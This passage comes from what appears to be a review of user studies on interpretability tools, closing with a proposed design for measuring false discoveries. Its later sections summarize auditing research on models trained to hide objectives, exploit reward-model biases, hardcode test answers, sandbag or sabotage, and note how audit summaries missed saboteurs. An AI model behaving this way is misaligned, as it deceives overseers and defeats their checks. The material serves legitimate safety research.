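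The search for negative emotions could have produced stronger evidence, but Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose or how often they chose the same one. One comment from the interviews was that steering sometimes took several attempts to give a meaningful result. Li and colleagues report this as a usability complaint, but it deserves more attention because an analyst who keeps changing the strength until the output makes sense is also making comparisons that nobody counts.

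Other researchers have asked outsiders to judge features directly. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no specialized knowledge spent about two hours each rating features of image models as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Using outsiders prevents the researchers' own hopes from influencing the scores. But an "interpretable" rating means only that someone saw a pattern, and the annotators in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues saw patterns in most random directions too. Asking people to predict a feature's activations is a harder test, but it is slow. Chiaburu and colleagues' test covered only two features and still took participants 25 minutes on average.

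### Hypotheses that experts liked

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and then ran a test with known answers. (A different team built SAE Semantic Explorer.) They had trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and wanted to know how its play changed during training. They ran the game transcripts through a second model that had an SAE and looked for features that became more or less common. A language model grouped similar features and turned each group into a hypothesis, such as that the player increasingly poses as Napoleon. For comparison, language models also summarized the transcripts and proposed hypotheses without an SAE.

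In the first study, three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They judged, yes or no, whether each hypothesis was worth exploring and whether they could easily apply it to new examples. In the second study, 32 volunteers read pairs of short excerpts and judged which came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them.

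| Source of the hypothesis | Developers found it worth exploring | Volunteers were more accurate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries by language models | 90% | 1 of 6 hypotheses |
| Groups of SAE features | 85% | 7 of 12 hypotheses |
| Single SAE features | 63% | Not tested |

The developers rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst in the test with volunteers. The volunteers saw only short excerpts, which put the summaries at a disadvantage because many describe strategies that develop over a whole game. The developers were also judging whether a hypothesis was worth exploring, and a hypothesis can be worth exploring without helping anyone tell early play from late. Even so, an analyst who reads a plausible label on a feature page makes the same kind of judgment as the developers, whose ratings were a poor guide to what helped the volunteers.

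Seven of the 12 hypotheses for groups of SAE features raised accuracy, but this is weak evidence that they helped, since about half would have done so by chance if they had made no difference. The size of some gains is better evidence. A hypothesis about "spheres of sovereignty", for example, raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. Another, about negotiating in foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points, partly because several of the pairs contained no example of it. These figures are rough, since each hypothesis received only about 15 responses on average.

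Yan and colleagues had also given a similar test to language models, which did significantly better with 26 of 29 groups of features and with 3 of 14 summaries. Feature groups helped more often than summaries for both the models and the volunteers, but a larger share of the feature groups helped the models. A team that checks its labels only with a language model may therefore overestimate how much the labels will help a person.

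### A diagram that raised trust

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a display of model internals for people with no technical background. In the study, 80 people recruited online designed an emotional support chatbot by writing its instructions. Part of the study was a randomized comparison in which one group saw a circular diagram of the chatbot's likely traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, and the other group did not. The software predicted these traits from the model's activations as the model processed the instructions.

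People who saw the diagram trusted their chatbot more but did not revise their instructions more often. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and the study did not measure whether it was.

Both groups guessed their chatbot's traits before anyone saw a diagram. Their guesses differed systematically from the software's scores on 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyze. Karny and colleagues take this as a reason to give people such tools. But the comparison treats the software's scores as correct, and some are doubtful. The team had checked the scores on instructions written to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in scores for traits such as toxicity and formality, but only 34 percent for hallucination. People may therefore sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the software about hallucination.

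### PatchLens

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, asked whether people with no training in AI can run interventions on a model. Their browser-based tool offers the logit lens and activation patching. The logit lens turns an activation partway through the model into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. The tool shows these words in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's.

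#### The workshop and the pilot

Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop where 13 graduate students in philosophy used the logit lens through short pieces of code. Of the ten students who completed the exercise, nine found something potentially interesting with their own prompts. To test whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, one student wrote a prompt that listed pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress" and ended with "pilot:". "Steward" ranked high in several earlier layers, but the top prediction in the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

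The same student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Another participant produced more variations of a prompt than they could read, and a third said the technique only pointed to interesting behavior. Several described, without being asked, a way to test whether the model used what the logit lens showed. Some said they trusted the technique because of their conversations with the workshop's leaders rather than because of its output, so people who use a tool alone may respond to it differently.

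The students who felt less able to explain language models afterwards had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction. It could also be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high ratings tend to score closer to average the second time, whatever happens in between.

Ten philosophy students from a later class then spent two hours with the first complete version of PatchLens. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their average was 51.9, well below the 68 that researchers use as the benchmark for acceptable usability, and individual scores ranged from 32.5 to 75. The students could not navigate the tool without outside help, so the team added a built-in walkthrough. Two students lost confidence in PatchLens after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading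 output. The team fixed that bug, but when a patch leaves the output unchanged, beginners still can't tell whether the activation doesn't matter, the prompts were badly chosen, or the tool is broken.

#### The randomized study

In the main study, Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people recruited online to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the parts of a language model. After exclusions, the PatchLens group had 32 people and the Transformer Explainer group had 29. Both groups then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

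| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 people | 1 of 29 people | Not given |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 | Cliff's delta −0.38 (−0.61 to −0.12) |

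The result for knowledge is inconclusive. The interval contains zero, so the tools may teach equally well, but it also contains a deficit of 2.78 questions for PatchLens, more than a fifth of the test. To show that two tools are equivalent, researchers first have to state how large a difference they would ignore. If that were one question, the whole interval would have to lie between −1 and 1. With scores this variable, the study would have needed about 150 people for an interval that narrow, and even then the interval would have fitted within those limits only if the two groups' averages were identical.

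The data rule out an advantage for PatchLens of more than about a third of a question. Lincroft and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways, and the Transformer Explainer group still scored higher each time. The difference shrank to 0.91 questions when they dropped an item that used the word "weights", which PatchLens does not teach, and to 0.54 when they restored six people they had excluded. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI at the start.

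The large difference in prompts measures only how active users were. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded. The PatchLens tutorial also supplies 18 examples and invites users to try their own. Many PatchLens users reused the tutorial's questions with new content. After an example about a favorite color, one asked the model to recall a favorite kind of pet. This suggests that people explore more once they have seen what kind of question to ask. The study did not test whether they drew correct conclusions from the answers.

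PatchLens users tended to report lower mental demand than users of the other tool. The difference was measured with Cliff's delta, which compares every user of one tool with every user of the other. The share of pairs in which the PatchLens user gave the lower rating was 38 percentage points larger than the share in which they gave the higher one. The p-value was 0.009, below the 0.0125 that a Bonferroni correction for the study's four measures of experience would require. The intervals for usability, engagement and clarity all included zero, and both tools again scored below the usability benchmark of 68.

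We can't tell whether PatchLens was less demanding because of its design or because it taught less vocabulary. In written comments, 45 percent of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 10 percent of PatchLens users. But 35 percent of PatchLens users had trouble with the controls, compared with 10 percent of Transformer Explainer users. One PatchLens user spent a long time on patching and still doubted that it had worked.

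### Older explanation methods

Before SAEs became popular, most explanation tools scored how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur, who later proposed rebuilding the field on Weick's theory, studied how data scientists used these tools. According to a summary by Lincroft and colleagues, the data scientists trusted the output too much and applied it beyond what the methods could support, so experience with machine learning evidently does not prevent over-trust.

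*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) criticized two common shortcuts. The first is the proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the real one. For example, researchers might ask people to predict an AI system's answer when the real job is to make a good decision with the system's help. People can predict the answer well without making good decisions. The second shortcut is to rely on subjective measures, which are people's own ratings and can be a poor guide to performance.

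Both warnings apply to feature browsers. Predicting where a feature will be active is a proxy for explaining why a classifier misclassifies stories, and most of the evidence for the browsers consists of ratings.

Few practitioners have described how they check explanations. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine used only models simple enough to read directly. The other 34 needed to verify that a separate explanation matched the model, as does anyone who relies on an SAE and a set of labels.

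### Do more accurate explanations help?

Researchers often score explanations by how accurately they reflect a model's reasoning, and assume that a higher score means people will understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 200 people with university degrees.

Each participant saw a series of wavy lines that an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes. The researchers had drawn each line at random and then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B, covering 30 of the line's 200 points. Peaks and valleys of similar size also occurred by chance, so the added one was hard to spot. A colored band marked the region that had supposedly decided the class, without showing whether it held a peak or a valley. Because there was no real AI system, the researchers could control exactly how accurate the band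 was. It overlapped the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. Participants predicted the class of 20 lines with feedback, then 20 more without it.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower with 70 or 55 percent overlap than with a perfect band (100 percent overlap). The result for 85 percent overlap was inconclusive, with an interval from 14.8 points lower than the perfect band to 1.7 points higher. It is therefore still unclear whether the modest differences between real explanation methods matter to users.

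Baer and colleagues decided in advance to treat a drop of less than 10 points as too small to matter, as a claim of equivalence requires. They could rule out a larger drop between 70 and 55 percent overlap, and they suggest that understanding collapses below some threshold. But people with 70 percent overlap scored only 4.4 points above guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence of how 70 and 55 percent overlap would compare in an easier task.

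Participants also fell into two groups that the averages don't show. Even with a perfect band, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80 percent right, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the band without understanding the rule, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words. This matters for feature browsers because analysts usually write descriptions of features, and someone who can predict a feature's activity may still label it wrongly.

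Participants' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. With 55 percent overlap, 37 percent of people agreed they understood how the AI system worked, compared with 59 percent of those who saw a perfect band. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the band was perfect, but most correlations were close to zero at the other levels.

### What recurs across the studies

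| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Known right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEfarer | 5 doctoral students | Explore a classifier | None | No | Liked rankings; wanted context and groups |
| ConceptViz | 12 computing students | Find and test features | None | No | Ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |
| Diplomacy, ratings | 3 developers | Rate 54 hypotheses | Other sources of hypotheses | No | Summaries rated highest |
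| Diplomacy, test | 32 volunteers | Pick the later excerpt | Same pairs without a hypothesis | Yes | 8 of 18 hypotheses helped |
| Trait diagram | 80 members of the public | Design a chatbot | No diagram | Only the software's scores | More trust, no more revisions |
| PatchLens | 61 non-experts | Learn how models write | Transformer Explainer | For the quiz only | Knowledge inconclusive; less mental demand |
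| Colored bands | 200 graduates | Predict a simulated AI | Four levels of accuracy | Yes | Worse below 85% overlap |

The best-supported finding is that approval of a tool or an explanation is a poor substitute for a test. Both the Diplomacy study and the experiment with colored bands support this, though their tasks were very different. Self-ratings still have some value, since within each group of the PatchLens study, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher on the quiz, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Ratings are less reliable for comparing tools, or when the explanation is wrong. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings stopped tracking accuracy once the band was partly misplaced. If that holds for feature labels, an analyst's confidence will be least informative on the pages with bad labels.

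People in several studies also found it easier to get an interesting result than to work out how far it applied. The philosophy students said so directly, and the students using SAEfarer had the same difficulty when their test sentences failed to activate a feature. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes mainly from what a few people said in interviews and surveys.

The claims made for feature browsers depend on even fewer people. Five doctoral students found error rankings helpful, 12 students approved of the way ConceptViz leads from a query to steering, and three developers found grouped SAE features more helpful than single ones. None of these studies used features with known meanings to test people who use feature browsers in their own work, so nobody knows how often such experts reach false conclusions.

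## Designing studies that can detect wrong conclusions

Visual analytics researchers took years to build tasks with known answers. The weaknesses of their earlier methods show how a tool can do well in a user study and still mislead people.

### How visual analytics tested its tools

Many early experiments gave people set tasks and measured time and errors. *The Challenge of Information Visualization Evaluation* (Plaisant, 2004) cites a survey of about fifty user studies, which usually asked people to locate or identify something and rarely to compare, cluster or correlate. A feature browser would pass such a test if users could quickly find feature 983 and read off its density, even if they misunderstood the feature. Plaisant also pointed out that anyone deciding whether to adopt a tool has to estimate the risk of errors and the chance of a discovery. A useful evaluation should therefore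 estimate both.

Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, tried to measure discovery by counting insights. Thirty people with biology degrees each explored gene measurements using one of five tools, all new to them, and thought aloud until they felt they would learn nothing more. A biologist scored the value of each observation from 1 to 5 and worked with a visualization expert to judge whether it was correct. Users of one tool, Spotfire, reported the most insights. Only two people made incorrect observations, both with the Hierarchical Clustering Explorer (HCE), possibly because they read its color scale backwards.

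This low error count offers only limited reassurance, because an insight counted as "incorrect" only if it came from misreading the display. Someone who says that many genes are more active at hour 4 can be right about the chart but wrong about the biology if the pattern would not recur in new cells. When Zgraggen and colleagues built the real relationships into their data, most of the patterns people reported were false. Participants' confidence is not a substitute for checking either, since with two of the five tools, they felt they were still learning after they had stopped reporting anything new.

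Counting insights can also rank the worse tool higher. Suppose users of one browser report 8 true findings and 2 false ones, while users of another report 12 true and 8 false. The second browser has the higher count, 20 insights to 10. But if a false finding does as much harm as a true one does good, the first is better, because subtracting false findings from true ones leaves 6 for the first and 4 for the second.

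In *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools*, Shneiderman and Plaisant (2006) raised a different objection to short sessions, that participants were hard to motivate and their insights were modest. They proposed following three to five experts for weeks or months as they worked on their own problems. In their example, five experts used a tool for up to six weeks and were observed for an hour a week. Two dropped out, but the other three all made what Shneiderman and Plaisant call important discoveries, such as a link between a gene and body composition. The tool was HCE, the one that two people had misread after 15 minutes of training. More training may explain the better result, though the experts also had a ranking feature that the earlier participants lacked.

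Long-term case studies show what a tool can do for people who know it well, but these studies have no comparison group, and the researchers often help the participants. HCIL's *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, a guide from the laboratory where Shneiderman and Plaisant worked, defines a tool's success by the analysts' success in their own work. By that definition, a false discovery also looks like a success until someone fails to reproduce it.

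Contests let researchers compare many tools on the same data. Plaisant helped organize one in 2003, with three pairs of datasets and about 40 tasks. Most of the eight entries described the tool's functions instead of what its users had found, so the judges had trouble comparing them. The VAST contest, which began in 2006 and later became the VAST Challenge, used artificial data with a planted answer, so judges could mark a conclusion wrong. But each team brought its own analysts as well as its own tool, so a win could be due to either. Entrants also knew there was something to find, so the contest couldn't measure how often people see a plot in data that contains none.

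### Planting answers in a model

Interpretability researchers can plant answers in several ways, and each leaves something unknown.

| What researchers plant | What they know | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| A behavior, through training | How they trained the model to act | Which features produce the behavior |
| A program, in a small model | Which part does each step | Whether results carry over to large models |
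| False labels on some feature pages | Which labels they swapped | Whether the remaining labels are right |
| Features from a random network | That training did not produce them | Whether they still respond reliably to a word |

Training a model to show a chosen behavior gives the most realistic task. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models on conversations in which the assistant shows the behavior, and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. Many of these models revealed the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to and checked that each still behaved as intended. For small models, software such as Google DeepMind's Tracr can instead compile a short program directly into a network's weights.

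All of these studies should include cases with nothing planted, because otherwise they can't measure false alarms. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) gave auditors pairs of similar models in which only one model had a hidden harmful behavior.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind, which Anthropic ran. The researchers trained a language model on documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One document ​claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

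Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

The game showed that people can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence for any particular tool. The successful teams had several tools, and the training data contained documents that described the biases outright, so a team could find the answer by searching them. The SAE also had an advantage because it had been trained on those same documents, as *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) notes. This is unlikely to be true of an SAE in an ordinary feature browser.

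The replication used a standard SAE on a similar model. One of its 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a movie or adding needless decimal places. But in the original model this feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its usual label might have led an auditor to dismiss it. The replication team also already knew the answer when they found the feature, and say they can't tell whether it would have helped someone who didn't.

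Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and no team can repeat the game once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately do badly on tests, had the same problem with one team and ten models.

### Auditing games with AI agents

AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic post, a single agent solved the original game in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, as people do, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42 percent. The developers had also used this game to improve the agent, so these figures may overstate how well it would do on a new game.

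AuditBench extends the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had a helper model write varied text for the investigated model to continue outside the chat format. SAEs helped little overall.

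One reason is that agents often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, the SAE returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Someone using a feature browser could also open the right page and draw the wrong conclusion.

AuditBench measures missed findings but not false ones. The agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, so nine wrong guesses do not lower its score. Every model also has a planted behavior, so "nothing is wrong" is never the correct answer.

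In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless versions as clean cases. An AI agent tested all five. A human researcher then read its reports and the most suspicious conversations, and classified all five versions correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but thousands of other conversations obscured those flags.

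Coin-flip guesses would all be correct only once in 32 sets of five, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the result comes from one expert, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and nobody tried the task without the agent.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) compared the same 71 auditors working with and without agents. Their average rate of successful attacks on an AI system was 4.0 percent without agents and 14.2 percent with them. The auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. A reliance drill would show how often they accepted a wrong assessment or report.

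### Four tasks for testing explanations

The 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez and colleagues proposes four tasks for measuring whether explanations help people:

- **Prediction:** people predict the model's behavior on new inputs.
- **Error identification:** they look at a wrong output and name its cause.
- **Intervention:** they propose a fix, and researchers check whether it works.
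- **Agreement:** several people describe the same feature, and researchers compare their descriptions.

For prediction, the score is

utility = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

This average can hide errors that the explanation caused. Suppose people predict 60 of 100 outputs correctly without an explanation and 70 with one. The explanation may have corrected 10 errors and caused none, or it may have corrected 25 and caused 15. A study of wrong conclusions should report the errors caused as well as the errors corrected.

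For agreement, Barez and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts each accept 80 percent of labels, they will agree 68 percent of the time by chance. If they agree on 74 percent, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.06/0.32, or 0.19. Both analysts can also make the same mistake, so even high agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

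The survey also recommends comparing results with baselines such as random directions and individual neurons. It acknowledges that expertise can distort the results, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor.

### A worked study

Suppose a team wants to know whether showing a null comparison reduces false discoveries. It randomly assigns people with some machine-learning experience to one of two feature browsers for the news classifier. Both browsers have the same pages and show the number of misfiled articles for each feature. One also shows the null comparison, which is the top of a ranking made after shuffling which articles count as misfiled. The other shows a chart of publication dates in the same space, so that both groups have equally full screens.

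Each person judges 30 claims of the form "The classifier misfiles stories that activate this feature more often than average." Ten are true and 20 are false:

1. To plant true claims, the team retrains the classifier on data in which it has deliberately mislabeled stories on certain topics, such as hospitals and shipping.
2. For false claims, it takes features that ranked high in the browser's sample by luck.
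3. It checks every claim on 1,000 new stories that activate the feature. It keeps a true claim only if the error rate is at least 10 percentage points above average, and a false one only if the rate is within 2 points of average.
4. It draws each person's claims from a larger pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd features.

True and false claims should have similar numbers of articles on their pages. Otherwise, participants could score well just by rejecting every claim with few articles.

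#### Payment

To give participants a reason to be careful, each starts with a $12 bonus, gains 20 cents for every true claim they report and loses 60 cents for every false one. Reporting a claim therefore raises the expected bonus only if the claim's probability p of being true satisfies 20p > 60(1 − p), or p > 75 percent. Sarma and colleagues used the same three-to-one penalty.

Participants also give a probability that each claim is true. For this they earn up to 10 cents:

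payment = 10 × (1 − (stated probability − outcome)²)

where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Someone who is 70 percent sure expects 7.9 cents for saying 70 percent, but only 7 cents for saying 100 percent, so honesty pays best.

#### Measures

Before collecting data, the team publishes its measures, its main comparison and its rules for excluding participants. In the example, a participant reports 6 true claims and 4 false ones.

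| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | False claims reported / all claims reported | 4/10 = 40% |
| Missed findings | True claims not reported / all true claims | 4/10 = 40% |
| Calibration | Average stated probability of reported claims − share that are true | 85% − 60% = 25 points too confident |
| Time | Average minutes per claim | 1.5 |

The false discovery rate is the main measure. But someone who reports nothing makes no false discoveries, so the team also has to check that the null comparison doesn't greatly increase missed findings.

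As in Zgraggen and colleagues' study, the false discovery rate also depends on the share of claims that are true. This participant reported 60 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones. If only one claim in ten had been true, the same percentages would have produced a false discovery rate of 75 percent. Publishing both percentages lets other researchers estimate the rate for a browser in which true findings are rarer.

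#### Sample size

The team decides that a fall in the false discovery rate from 40 to 30 percent would be worth detecting. It expects individual rates to have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Chance contributes about 15, because each person reports only around ten claims, and real differences between people contribute about 20 (15² + 20² = 25²). The number of people needed in each group is

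n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)² = 2 × 7.84 × (25/10)² = 98

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a fall of 20 points would take 25 people per group, while detecting a fall of 5 points would take 392.

Giving each participant twice as many claims would reduce the number of participants needed per group only from 98 to about 81, because it would not reduce the differences between people. If missed findings vary by the same amount and the two browsers are really equal on them, 98 participants per group also gives an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase of more than 10 points in missed findings.

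### What five participants can reveal

A small pilot should come first. Using the same calculation as for the SAEfarer pilot, five participants have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of revealing a problem that affects 20 percent of users, and eleven have a 91 percent chance. If even one participant can't find the report button, it needs moving, whatever share of users would miss it.

Accuracy is different because researchers have to estimate a rate. Even if all five participants judge a claim correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 45 percent. At that rate, all five would still be right about one time in 20. Comparing two browsers is even harder. With five people per group and the same standard deviation of 25 points, the 95 percent interval for the difference would extend about 36 points in each direction. A browser that cut false discoveries by 10 points could easily look worse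 than the one it replaced.

### Experts, realism and AI models

Few people are experts in feature browsers, so a team may not be able to recruit 196 of them. About 50 could be enough if each expert used both browsers with different claims, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores. But an expert who starts with the browser that shows a null comparison may remember what chance can produce when using the plain one, which would make the two browsers look more alike. A team could instead run the full study with trained students and use a few experts to check whether experts make the same kinds of mistakes as the students.

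Planted answers may also make tools look better than they are. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for unexpected behavior in models responding mostly to real users' prompts. One model misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. From such experiments they made claims that a particular edit would change a behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points.

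An AI agent then judged the claims with and without tools that read the model's activations, including SAE features with their descriptions. None of the tools improved its judgments, although all three kinds had helped in earlier games with planted behaviors. The agent could not steer or patch the model, since this might have given away the answer, so the result does not apply to those methods. It also doesn't show whether the tools would help people, but these claims would be good material for studying that because they have measured answers and nobody had to plant the behavior.

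The best AI models may already be able to judge the 30 claims in the worked study. Participants recruited online could paste each page into a chatbot, and the study would then measure the chatbot's judgment instead of theirs. The team could give everyone the same assistant and record its use, or test people alone, an AI model alone, and people with the model. It shouldn't count 100 runs of one model as 100 participants, because the runs can all make the same mistake.

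If the model alone does as well as people using it, the study should switch to a task where people still improve the result. In the sabotage audit, that task was reading the suspicious conversations that the agent had left out of its summary.
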